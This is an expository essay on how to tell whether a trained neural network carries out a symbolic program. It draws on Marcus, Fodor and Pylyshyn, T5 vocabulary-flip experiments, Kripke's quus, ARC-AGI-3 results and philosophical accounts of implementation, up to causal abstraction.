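# Determining whether a trained neural network implements symbolic computation

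## The question and the concepts it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are right. A symbolic program, the kind people write by hand, stores values in variables and applies the same operations whatever those values are. Training could in principle produce weights that carry out a symbolic program, with its variables and operations spread over thousands of numbers in a form that nobody designed. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) argued that the only way to find out whether a given network does this is to look for a mapping between the parts of the network and the parts of the program.

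Marcus, a cognitive scientist who favours hybrids of networks and symbolic code, started from the observation that AI researchers sometimes build symbol manipulation into a system without acknowledging it, or without noticing. His example is OpenAI's 2019 Rubik's cube solver, in which a learned network handled the physical manipulation and a conventional symbolic procedure, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out the solution. OpenAI's paper used the word "neural" 13 times but never used "symbolic".

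In that case the symbolic part was a separate piece of code, and a careful reader could spot it. A network that has learned everything from data offers no such clue. Marcus wrote that its designer could stumble onto something with the same structure as a symbolic logic chip and never know. So neither the word "neural" nor the designer's intentions can settle whether a network implements symbolic computation. Even where a mapping between the two exists, it may be hard to find, as the mapping from chemistry to physics was. Marcus bet that any robust system would turn out to have some mechanism for variables. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher who had debated him in December 2019, bet that networks could achieve something "symbolic-like" by quite different means. Marcus wrote that we can't tell unless we look.

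Marcus was writing when GPT-2 was a leading language model, and he could point to its blunders as a sign that the machinery was missing. When told that six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 put the total at seventeen. That kind of evidence has largely disappeared. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, concluded that networks now combine ideas, produce novelty and learn from few examples in ways that cognitive scientists had long taken as signs of symbols in the human mind. If behaviour no longer separates the two camps, Marcus's case for looking inside networks is stronger now than when he made it. However, he offered only the analogy with chemistry and no test for a good mapping.

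### Variables, instances, bindings and operations

Marcus builds symbol manipulation from four components, all familiar from school algebra. A *variable* is a placeholder, such as x. An *instance* is a particular value, such as 3. A *binding* ties the variable to the instance, so that x currently equals 3. An *operation*, such as addition, is defined over the variable rather than any one value. In y = x + 2, binding x to 3 gives 5 and binding it to 1,000,001 gives 1,000,003, even if no one has tried 1,000,001 before.

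A program that swaps two values shows the components at work over several steps:

```
temp = a
a = b
b = temp
```

Let a start at 3 and b at 7. The first line binds temp to 3. The second binds a to 7, and the old value of a is now stored only in temp. The third binds b to 3. The numbers 3 and 7 don't appear anywhere in the program, so a search for it inside a network would have to find one part of the network's state that carries the value of a, another that carries the value of b, and a process that moves whatever value is in one to the other.

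If a and b can only be digits from 0 to 9, a lookup table with 100 rows, one for each starting pair, gives the right answer every time. The table contains no variables, and its rows are independent, so someone could corrupt the row for (3, 7) without affecting the row for (3, 8). Anyone who tries only digits and sees only the answers cannot tell the table from the program.

The open question concerns bindings and operations that work through them, rather than symbols themselves. Marcus counts as a symbol any encoding that other parts of a system use, including the bit pattern that stands for a letter and the output unit that stands for a word. As far as he can tell, every current system has symbols in this sense.

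### Three levels of description

David Marr, who studied vision, separated three kinds of question about an information-processing system. The *computational* level covers what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution looks like. The *algorithmic* level covers which representations and steps produce the solution, and the *implementation* level covers how physical parts carry out those steps. Griffiths and colleagues explain the distinction with one of Marr's examples, the flight of birds. One can ask about the aerodynamics that make flight possible, or about the feathers, muscles and bones that birds use to fly.

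The swap has a one-line description at the computational level: (a, b) becomes (b, a). At the algorithmic level there are several candidates. Besides the program with temp there is this one:

```
a = a + b
b = a - b
a = a - b
```

If a and b again start at 3 and 7, a becomes 10, then b becomes 3, then a becomes 7. The result is the same, but this program has no third variable and temporarily stores the number 10, which the first program never does. Either algorithm can run on silicon, on paper or, conceivably, in the activity of a network. So a claim that a network "does swapping" may be true at the computational level while leaving open which algorithm the network runs, or whether it runs anything that should be called an algorithm.

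Griffiths and colleagues think this ambiguity has misled people about human minds as well. When someone's behaviour fits the rules of logic, it is tempting to suppose that the person applies those rules internally. But logic may simply be the right description of the problem, and a quite different process may approximate its solutions. They suggest that symbolic systems belong mainly at the computational level, for people and for networks, which learn from data that symbolic systems such as language, mathematics and computer code have generated. Marcus's question is about the algorithmic level. (The word "implementation" causes some trouble here. Marr used it for the physical level. In most of the later literature, a network *implements* an algorithm when it carries the algorithm out, and that relation can hold between an algorithm and the numbers in a simulated network with no mention of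 hardware.)

### Implementing symbols or replacing them

No one has seriously doubted that a neural network *can* run a symbolic program. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that one need only use the network to implement a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. They mentioned the VAX, a computer of the period whose circuits form a network of threshold-like elements that pass excitation to one another. At the level where it processes representations, the VAX is an ordinary stored-program machine.

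Their quarrel was with connectionism, the project of explaining thought by networks of simple units, and they put a choice to its supporters. A network might be an account of how the brain implements symbols, in which case the symbolic theory of thought stands as before. Or it might be a theory of thought without symbols, and then it has to explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Marcus calls these options *implementational* and *eliminative* connectionism. (Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves use "eliminativist" for the more radical view that psychology can do without representations of any kind, which connectionists do not hold.)

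Fodor and Pylyshyn also defined a symbolic, or "Classical", system more exactly, as one whose complex representations have parts that are themselves representations, and whose operations respond to that structure. They compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it, the machine writes P. The expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and the same operation works on any conjunction, however complicated. The second machine has a node labeled "A and B" that, when active, excites a connected node labeled "A". The "A" node is not part of the "A and B" node, and erasing or changing the labels would not affect how the machine runs.

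That last observation bears on every study that names the parts of a network. A researcher can find a unit that is active whenever the input mentions cats and call it the "cat" unit, but that label is the researcher's interpretation. Fodor and Pylyshyn required more than a correspondence between symbols and physical states, because they held that the physical counterparts of the symbols, and of the relations among them, must cause the system's behaviour. This requirement partly provides the test that Marcus left out, and formal definitions of implementation have since made such causal requirements precise.

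Some positions fall between the two options. Marcus allowed for hybrids. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) defend *limitivism*, an idea one of them, Paul Smolensky, put forward in 1988. On this view, networks approach symbol systems in some limit, perhaps of size or of training, but in practice realise them only approximately. If they are right, yes or no will often be the wrong kind of answer, and it is better to ask how closely a network follows a symbolic algorithm and on which inputs it departs from it.

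### The parts of a network

A unit in a neural network takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight on its connection, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. With inputs 1.0 and 0.5 and weights 2 and −3, the sum is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A common function keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this unit would output 0.5. Units are arranged in *layers*, each feeding the next, and the list of numbers at a layer between input and output is a *hidden state*. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point or an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry.

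Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a starting vector. It then keeps one running vector, called the *residual stream*, for each token position. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so a later layer can often still read what an earlier one added. The hidden state "at layer 10, position 4" is the content of the stream at the fourth token after ten layers have added their results.

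Feedforward blocks and *attention heads* do the reading and writing. Feedforward blocks work on one position at a time, with units like the one above. Attention heads carry information between positions. A head at one position scores the positions available to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix what the positions hold. When one position receives nearly all the weight, the head in effect copies from it. Interpretability researchers use *circuit* to mean a set of such components that together produce some behaviour.

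Griffiths and colleagues point out that attention resembles memory addressing in a conventional computer, since information at one location determines which other location the system reads. They also describe *induction heads*, which arise during training and copy material from the input largely regardless of what it is. Where such a head looks is to some extent independent of what it finds there, which is roughly what an operation over a variable needs. But this is only a resemblance, and the same transformer has feedforward blocks that could easily hold a 100-row table. The architecture does not determine which solution training will find.

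### The binding problem

Of Marcus's four components, binding is the one that vectors seem least suited to. McCoy and colleagues show why with a simple scheme in which the vector for a sentence is the sum of the vectors for its words. The scheme is one version of the *linear representation hypothesis*, a common assumption that networks encode features as directions in their hidden states. If *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], then *dogs jump* is [2.6, 1.5]. Now let *cats* be [1.5, 0.4] and *chase* be [−0.7, 1.1]:

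- cats chase dogs: [1.5 − 0.7 + 2.0, 0.4 + 1.1 − 0.3] = [2.8, 1.2]
- dogs chase cats: [2.0 − 0.7 + 1.5, −0.3 + 1.1 + 0.4] = [2.8, 1.2]

The sentences have different meanings but the same code. A later layer that receives only [2.8, 1.2] must process them identically, because the vector does not indicate which animal is chasing. Longer vectors do not help, because addition gives the same result in any order. The same problem arises with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and with "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P".

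Neuroscientists call this the *binding problem*. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) traces a simple form of it in neural networks back to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. In the paper's example, a network has separate features for red, green, apple and pear. When its input contains an apple and a pear, one red and one green, all four features are active, but they don't indicate which fruit is red.

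In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn considered fixing this by using different vectors for *cats as subject* and *cats as object*, and thought it hopeless. "Mary as subject" and "Mary as object" would then be unrelated features, so nothing a system learned about one would apply to the other. The features also wouldn't show who loves or hates whom. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally has the features John as agent, loves, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hates, and Sally as patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary has the same features. Finer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would distinguish the two beliefs, but the system would soon need about as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

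Greff and colleagues survey better solutions. A network can keep a separate slot for each object. It can mark the features that belong together, for instance by making the relevant neurons fire in synchrony. Or it can multiply each item's vector by a vector for its role before adding, as tensor product representations do. Transformers have slots of a kind, because each token has its own position, and at the first layer *cats* and *dogs* occupy different vectors. These slots don't fully solve the problem, because position in the text is not the same as grammatical role. In "the dogs that cats chase", the dogs come first but the cats do the chasing. And when the network predicts the next word, the vector at the last position has to contain whatever the prediction requires from the whole sentence, so information about several items and their roles still ends up in one vector.

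In 2020, Greff and colleagues argued that existing networks could not bind information flexibly, and that this was the underlying reason they generalised worse than people. McCoy and colleagues now think that trained networks have learned a solution based on multiplication without anyone building it in.

### What makes a computation symbolic

A search also needs a standard for success, and researchers have used the word "symbolic" for very different things. In *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022) found seven criteria in use in the literature on language processing, most of them neither necessary nor sufficient. Some are easy to set aside. Whether a person programmed the rules by hand concerns a system's origin, not how it computes. A network that handles equations with letters in them has symbols in its input and output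 but may have none in between. The table compares four of the remaining criteria with one that Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues add, the use of abstract rules.

| Criterion | Difficulty | What evidence could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| People can read the representations | Non-symbolic models can have readable features, and a symbolic computation can be too large for anyone to follow | None that would settle it; readability depends partly on the reader |
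| The representations are discrete | Perceptrons, an early type of network, can use discrete units without symbols, and symbolic computation can be analogue | Measurements of hidden states, though neither result would decide the question |
| The system generalises beyond its training data | Associations between similar inputs also generalise to some extent | Tests of behaviour, which leave rival explanations of a success |
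| Memory is separate from the processor that reads and writes it | A system can have such a memory and still follow rules tied to particular inputs | Changes to a stored value, followed by a check on which components use it |
| Rules mention no particular input | A system with a rule for each input can look the same from outside | Changes to internal values across many inputs, including new combinations |

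Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues defend the last two. Their example of an abstract rule is "map any input to itself", which they contrast with "map *a* to *a* and *b* to *b*". The two rules produce identical behaviour in a system that recognises only *a* and *b*, but only the first is abstract, as with the swap program and its lookup table.

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues connect the two criteria through entanglement. If every part of a system's state depends on every other part, they argue, an input can only affect the system as a whole, and no part can hold a general rule unchanged as inputs vary. A truly abstract rule therefore needs some internal separation between what stores the rule and what carries the current input. The cognitive scientists C. Randy Gallistel and Adam Philip King had concluded from similar premises that neural networks cannot compute symbolically. Buder-Gröndahl and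 colleagues rightly do not go that far, because the degree of entanglement in a trained network has to be measured. They also note that the criterion does not require the memory to be in a particular place. A network could act as the processor in a larger symbolic system whose memory is the text the network reads and writes, an idea they drew from experiments on a transformer named T5.

The answer can also depend entirely on how "symbol" is defined. In the classical account of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, symbols are patterns that combine into expressions, expressions can stand for things or for procedures, and processes create, change, copy and destroy them. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, reduces a symbol to an atom, which contains no smaller atoms and is distinct from other atoms. Under this definition, each unit of a plain feedforward network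 is a symbol with a number attached, and the network is a "hybrid symbol system". This result suits Rosenbloom, who hopes to reconcile two research traditions, but a definition that every network satisfies before training cannot be used to distinguish one trained network from another. He says that whether networks have symbols in the traditional sense seems unresolvable to him without more evidence.

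A network can fail the criteria that Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues defend. Suppose a researcher believes she has found where a network stores the variable a while it swaps 3 and 7, and she overwrites the 3 there with a 9. If the network runs the program and she has the right place, 9 should become the new value of b, 7 should still become the new value of a, and the same pattern should hold for other digits and pairs. There is no reason to expect a network that has memorised 100 separate answers to behave so regularly. If the edit does nothing or produces nonsense, she may have picked the wrong place or the wrong program, and she cannot tell which from a single failure.

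## What a network's behaviour can show

A lookup table has outputs only for the inputs it stores, so researchers can test a network for memorisation by withholding some inputs from its training. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, applied this test to one of the simplest rules, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

### The identity test

Marcus used multilayer perceptrons, plain layered networks, with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. Each input was a binary number, with one digit per unit, and the correct output was the same number. A network trained on all 1,024 numbers learned them all. A network trained only on the even numbers did not extend the rule to odd ones. Given ten 1s, it produced nine 1s and a 0. *Relations between Variables* (2003) gives a four-digit version, in which 1111 becomes 1110.

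Even binary numbers end in 0. Throughout training, then, the last input unit was off and the last output unit had a target of 0. Back-propagation, the usual training procedure, adjusts each weight into an output unit by this amount:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit

For the units Marcus used, the error signal is (target − output) × output × (1 − output). Suppose the last output unit gives 0.6 when its target is 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The error signal is (0 − 0.6) × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.144, so a weight from a hidden unit with activation 1 falls by 0.072. Every training example pushes the weight in the same direction, and eventually the unit's output is close to 0 on every input.

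The formula doesn't include the other output units. The first three may have learned to copy their digits perfectly, but that has no effect on the weights into the fourth. The weight change is also proportional to the activation of the sending unit, so the weights leaving the last input unit, which is always at 0, keep their random starting values. Marcus calls this *training independence*. The output units jointly shape a shared hidden layer, but each still has to learn its own weights from that layer. Adding hidden units or layers made no difference in his simulations.

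To test whether the network failed only because it had no chance to learn how to use the last digit, Marcus first trained a network on identity with all ten digits in use, then trained it to reverse strings with even numbers only. It still did not reverse the odd numbers correctly.

However, the result depends on how the input encodes a number. If a single input unit carries the whole number as its activation, and a single weight connects it to a single output unit, then a weight of 1 copies any number, and the network can learn that weight from a few examples. Marcus accepts that such a network implements an operation over a variable. His test is therefore evidence only against a particular combination of coding scheme and training procedure, which many psychological models of the time shared. He did not present it as a result about neural networks in general.

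The output 1110 isn't strictly a mistake either, because "copy three digits and write 0" fits the training examples as well as "copy four digits" does. People don't generalise from the examples to the first rule, though.

### What failures and successes rule out

As Marcus points out, a network does not implement a program if the two make different predictions. This test can rule out a program without examining the network's internals or rejecting one by one the possible mappings between them, which are too numerous to list. Agreement is weaker evidence, since many different processes can produce the same outputs on a limited set of inputs.

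One of Marcus's simulations shows how a network's success can mislead. He trained a network to read sentences word by word and predict the next word. The training sentences were "John loves Mary", "John loves Susan", "Bill loves Mary" and "Bill loves Susan". When he then gave it "John blickets", with an invented verb, it predicted both Mary and Susan, with activations of about 0.70. A person might well do the same. But when Marcus continued the training with "John blickets Susan" alone, the prediction of Susan rose and the prediction of Mary fell. People who hear that John blickets Susan don't become less willing to accept that he blickets Mary. The network had treated the two names alike because their training had been nearly identical, and its predictions for them diverged once their training differed.

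Failures also need careful interpretation. The network that returns 1110 is not running the identity program, but it could be running one that copies three digits and writes 0, which is just as symbolic. A system can also have a rule and make mistakes in applying it. People lose track of sentences with several nested clauses, and researchers have attributed this to limited memory rather than a missing rule. Griffiths and colleagues think similar explanations may account for some of the failures of networks on long inputs. A recurring error that the rule cannot explain, such as a last digit that is always 0, is harder to attribute to a mistake in applying the rule.

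### Flipped vocabularies

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues looked for patterns of this kind in T5, a transformer from 2020. T5 had already learned from a large body of text, and they trained it further on four tasks involving strings of letters. The first was to copy or reverse a string, depending on an instruction. The other three were to detect whether one string was a copy or a reversal of another, whether a string was a palindrome, and whether any letter occurred more than once.

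The letters came from two non-overlapping vocabularies of ten letters each. In the *zero-shot* condition, T5 was trained on one vocabulary and tested on the other. In the *vocabulary-flip* condition, each vocabulary was paired with one answer during training, and the test swapped the pairing. For instance, training strings with a repeated letter used only the first vocabulary, and those without one used only the second. In some runs, 1% or 10% of the training examples broke the pairing as a hint that the answer did not depend on the vocabulary.

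| Task and correct answer | Zero-shot | Flip, no mixing | Flip, 1% mixing | Flip, 10% mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a copy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Write a reversal | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detect: copy | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detect: reversal | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Detect: palindrome | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Detect: no palindrome | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
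| Detect: repetition | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Detect: no repetition | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Random guessing would score about 0.50 on the detection tasks, so T5 wasn't simply guessing when it scored near zero. It had learned which letters went with which answer, and it kept applying that association to strings for which it was wrong. Nothing in training contradicted the association until 10% mixing was introduced. T5 then solved every task except repetition detection, where it never scored above 0.30. This may be partly because the association still held for nine in ten training examples. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suspect that the task is also harder, because detecting copies and palindromes depends on comparing letters at particular positions, whereas a repeated letter can appear anywhere.

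But without the misleading pairing, the same model detected repetitions among unfamiliar letters with at least 0.96 accuracy. So the failure shows that one set of trained weights did not apply the rule, but not whether T5 can learn it. The zero-shot successes are harder to interpret.

### The missing premise

It is natural to conclude from a high score that the model has learned the rule. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues set out what this conclusion requires:

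1. A rule describes the task.
2. The model succeeds at the task.
3. The model would fail at the task if it had not internalised the rule.

The conclusion that the model has internalised the rule follows only if all three premises hold. The 100-row table for swapping digits satisfies the first two but contains no general rule. According to Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues, studies of language models have often assumed the third without evidence, because nobody knew how well a model without the rule would do.

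They sketch how T5 might have passed the zero-shot test without a rule. Suppose the starting vector, or *embedding*, of one letter is (0, 1), that of another is (1, 0), and only the first letter occurs in training. A network could learn to recognise a repetition of the first letter by comparing the vectors of its two occurrences entry by entry, so that 0 matches 0 and 1 matches 1. The second letter calls for the same comparisons, so the network would succeed on a letter absent from its training because the embeddings are similar.

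This may not be an alternative to a symbolic rule, since computers also handle values piece by piece. Marcus explains that they copy a number by copying all its bits in parallel. If a network's comparisons worked for every entry and every value an entry could take, they would differ little from a general test of equality. If they didn't cover every case, a letter whose embedding contained a value that never occurred in training could make the network fail, but it wouldn't affect the rule. The 1 in the last position of Marcus's test was such a value. T5 may have avoided this problem because earlier training had already given the letters similar embeddings, a possibility that Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest but did not test.

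Li and Webb (2026) tested the third premise in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small transformers from scratch on sequences that follow the pattern ABA or ABB. The network receives one complete sequence of arbitrary tokens and the first two tokens of another, and must complete the second in the same pattern. In some training sets, certain tokens appeared only as A and others only as B, much like T5's paired vocabularies. Accuracy on new sequences of the same kind was close to perfect whether none or all of the tokens had fixed roles.

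Li and Webb then edited the internal state that should carry the pattern, so that a network relying on it would switch to the other pattern's answer. The edit worked in 98% of trials when tokens had no fixed roles, but almost never when every token had a fixed role. A failed edit could mean that the network stores the pattern elsewhere. In at least one case, though, behaviour supports the simpler explanation that the network does not rely on the pattern, because networks with a small vocabulary and fixed roles failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. In networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and no fixed roles, the edit rarely worked at first and began to work after much more training. Accuracy was high throughout, so it did not reveal this change.

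Plain multilayer perceptrons, the kind Marcus had used, also failed the reversed test after training on a small vocabulary with fixed roles and did better as the vocabulary grew. This is compatible with the 1998 result, because tokens of both kinds could be correct answers during Li and Webb's training, whereas Marcus's last output unit never had a target of 1. But it suggests that the variety of the training data matters more, and the architecture less, than his argument implies.

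Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that no test, however long, could replace the third premise. They use an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which someone has only ever added numbers below 57. All their answers fit addition, but they also fit *quus*, a function that equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. Testing larger numbers would rule out this version of quus, but not versions that differ from addition only at even larger numbers.

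Barman and colleagues also found something like quus in practice. The models they tested on addition, which were not frontier systems, were almost always right on numbers up to the longest length in their training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range, but accuracy still dropped sharply beyond it. Kripke's argument, though, applies to people as much as to machines, so it cannot by itself show that networks in particular lack rules. For the narrower question of which program a network runs, its internal workings are evidence as well as its past answers. Unlike a program for plus, a program for quus has to check whether its inputs reach 57, so the two differ internally even where their answers agree.

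### Text as external memory

In the flip condition without mixing, T5 scored 0.72 to 0.75 when it had to write out a string and at most 0.10 when it had to classify one. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues propose that T5 could use the text itself as memory in the writing task.

T5 writes a string one letter at a time. At each step it has to attend to the right position in the input and reproduce the letter there. It copies a string by starting at the beginning and moving forward one place per step, and reverses it by starting at the end and moving back. These movements can be the same whatever the letters are, just as a computer can read from a memory address regardless of what is stored there. Producing a letter corresponds to writing to memory, and T5 can read back what it has written. A detection task, by contrast, allows only a single output, so any intermediate results have to stay inside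 the network. On this proposal, the network is the processor of a symbolic system and the input and output text are its memory, even if nothing inside the network is symbolic.

The experiment's result is consistent with the proposal but could have another explanation. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues acknowledge that T5's earlier training had probably made it good at reproducing tokens, which would help with writing whether or not the proposal is correct.

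The idea has become more relevant since 2022, because current models often write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Claude Opus 5 translated unfamiliar puzzles into algebraic notation and formulated its own equations for reflections. When a model solves a problem this way, the network and its notes produce the solution together, and the symbol manipulation may happen mostly in the notes.

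*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a 2026 essay prompted by a language model's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, argues for a similar division of labour. It treats formal notation as an external tool, for people and networks alike, and attributes the intelligence to a network that recognises promising patterns. As evidence, it compares two Google DeepMind systems for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The 2024 system worked in a formal proof language and reached silver-medal level, and the 2025 system reasoned in ordinary language and reached gold. The 2025 result shows that a model can do excellent mathematics without strictly formal steps. But that system was also a year newer, so its improvement may have had other causes. Its results also don't show how the network chose what to write, and a symbolic mechanism inside it could have produced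 the informal text.

### What stronger models change

Failures on simple abstract rules used to be easy to find. In 2024, Lewis and Mitchell gave people and language models letter-string analogies, such as "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?", some with a rearranged alphabet. People averaged 75.3% and GPT-4 45.2%, according to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026). *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work in which models did better on rearranged alphabets when they could run code. So part of the difficulty may have been keeping track of an unfamiliar order rather than seeing the analogy.

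ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out how each one functions. R&D World reports that every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out, although people could solve all the games. By November 2026, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. In one set of runs, the slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. A stored list of answers to familiar questions could not account for these results. They are strong evidence that the models can pick up new regularities and use them, but many internal processes could give them that ability.

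Griffiths and colleagues had already found the traditional signs of symbol use in weaker models, and had drawn a similar conclusion, that these signs can no longer establish that a mind uses symbols at the algorithmic level. Even in GPT-2's output, about 67% of sentences had a syntactic structure that appeared in no training sentence. Later models could write a proof that there are infinitely many primes as a Shakespearean poem. Networks still had weaknesses, such as sensitivity to capitalisation and misspelling, but people also follow rules imperfectly.

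The best reply is Goodale and Mascarenhas's *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026). They re-examined one of the systems that Griffiths and colleagues rely on, a small transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained in 2023 to infer the rules of miniature languages from a few examples. Words in these languages stand for coloured discs or for operations on them, such as "repeat three times". Goodale and Mascarenhas tried 100 new expressions, varying which word stood for which colour. The network got 51 of the expressions right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none. It had trained on rules with outputs of two to eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat a disc nine times or once. Repeating a disc once is the identity function, which Marcus had also tested.

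These failures concern one small model, and it would be unwise to expect them in systems that master ARC-AGI-3. Goodale and Mascarenhas also have an objection that no score can answer. In a language with only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*, a list of the four gives perfect behaviour but doesn't explain why everyone who knows one of them knows them all. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted that explanation, so high scores alone don't fully answer their challenge. But the objection concerns what a theory of minds should explain, not what a particular network computes. Goodale and Mascarenhas themselves allow that a system could implement the four-sentence language as a list, while a symbolic description still captured the pattern.

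A more vulnerable step in the argument of Griffiths and colleagues is the assumption that the networks are *subsymbolic*, meaning that they work without symbols at the algorithmic level. From this they infer that behaviour the networks share with people cannot be a sign of symbols in people. If the networks turned out to run symbolic programs, the behaviour could still count as evidence for symbols in both. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their research agenda includes studying the internal mechanisms of networks to find out.

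## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

Looking inside a network can show whether it runs a program only if there is a standard for what counts as running one. The least demanding standard is the *simple mapping account*, which *Computation in Context* (2024) describes. This account pairs the states of a physical system with the states of a program. If the program goes from state m1 to state m2, then the system must go from any state paired with m1 to one paired with m2. Philosophers widely regard this account as untenable, because even a rock seems to satisfy it.

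### Rocks, walls and clocks

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object runs every *finite-state automaton*, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, David Chalmers (1996) goes through the argument for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock's surroundings affect it constantly, so it is never in the same physical condition twice. We can call the conditions it passes through in the first minute s1, those in the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. If A corresponds to "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B to "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA over the seven minutes, as the automaton does.

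The trick works for any automaton. With a and b starting at 3 and 7, the swap program passes through four states, written here as the values of a, b and temp: (3, 7, –), (3, 7, 3), (7, 7, 3) and (7, 3, 3). If we match these states to the rock's first four minutes, the rock has swapped 3 and 7. John Searle argued in less detail for a similar conclusion in 1990, using the example of a wall that, under the right interpretation, runs the word processor WordStar.

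Chalmers replied that the rock matches a single run of the program, whereas a program also determines what would happen in all the other runs. The labelling doesn't specify what the rock would have done from (4, 8, –). Even in the run that did occur, a change in the weather at 12:02 might have put the rock into a state with no label. Chalmers therefore required the transitions to be reliable. A system in a state that corresponds to m1 must go on to one that corresponds to m2, regardless of how it reached the first state. This must hold for every transition in the program, including those that never occur.

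He then found that this requirement isn't enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a long series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's states can stand for the automaton's run from its usual starting state. If that run misses some of the automaton's states, the clock's states with the dial at 2 can stand for a run that starts from one of them, and so on until every state is covered. Every transition is reliable, so by this requirement an object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input.

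Automata with inputs are harder to fake, because the system has to respond differently to different inputs. But a system can still qualify if it produces the right outputs and keeps a record of every input so far, because each possible record can stand for the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. Chalmers's example is a device that outputs 0 whatever it receives. If it also has a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as running a program that tests each number for primality and then outputs 0 either way. Chalmers found this counterintuitive but saw no way to avoid it for automata of this kind. He noted that a giant lookup table might also qualify, so a definition of this sort can't distinguish the swap program from its 100-row table.

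### Separate parts

Chalmers blamed the problem on the fact that these automata have states without parts, and proposed using *combinatorial state automata* instead. The state of such an automaton is a list of components, each with its own rule for computing its next value from the current values and the input. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a distinct region of the system and the rules hold for every combination of values.

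For the swap program, this means one region for a, one for b and one for temp. If someone changes the b region from 7 to 8 just before the line "a = b", the a region must end up at 8. A system fails this test if each region records only its own past and the inputs, because changing the b region then cannot affect the a region.

A loophole would remain if every region recorded the past of all the regions, because the right labels would again be available for every combination. But with three regions, each record would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10^47 times longer after 100 steps, so no real object could do this. Chalmers thought such systems should not count as implementations even in principle. He suggested requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition but left the details open.

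He also suspected that requiring separate regions was too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves values around and tracks them with pointers, so no fixed region belongs to any one variable. But if the components can correspond to arbitrary overlapping states of the whole system, the requirement that they be independent becomes too weak to prevent the old problem. How much overlap to allow has become a practical question for neural networks, where many variables can share the same units.

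### Causal models

Unlike the events in a rock over a morning, a neural network's computation is easy to rerun with one detail changed, because a researcher can read and overwrite every number in the network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this to turn ideas like Chalmers's into a definition that experiments can test.

They describe the program and the network as *causal models*. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. An *intervention* replaces a mechanism, most simply with a fixed value, and the rest of the model runs as usual. If a program reuses a variable, as the swap program does with `a`, its causal model needs a separate variable for each moment at which the value can change.

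"Variable" has a broader meaning here than it had for Marcus. The activation of a single unit is a causal variable, and even a lookup table is a causal model, with one mechanism that lists all the answers. So proving that a network implements some algorithm doesn't show that the network is symbolic. That depends on whether the algorithm has bindings and general operations.

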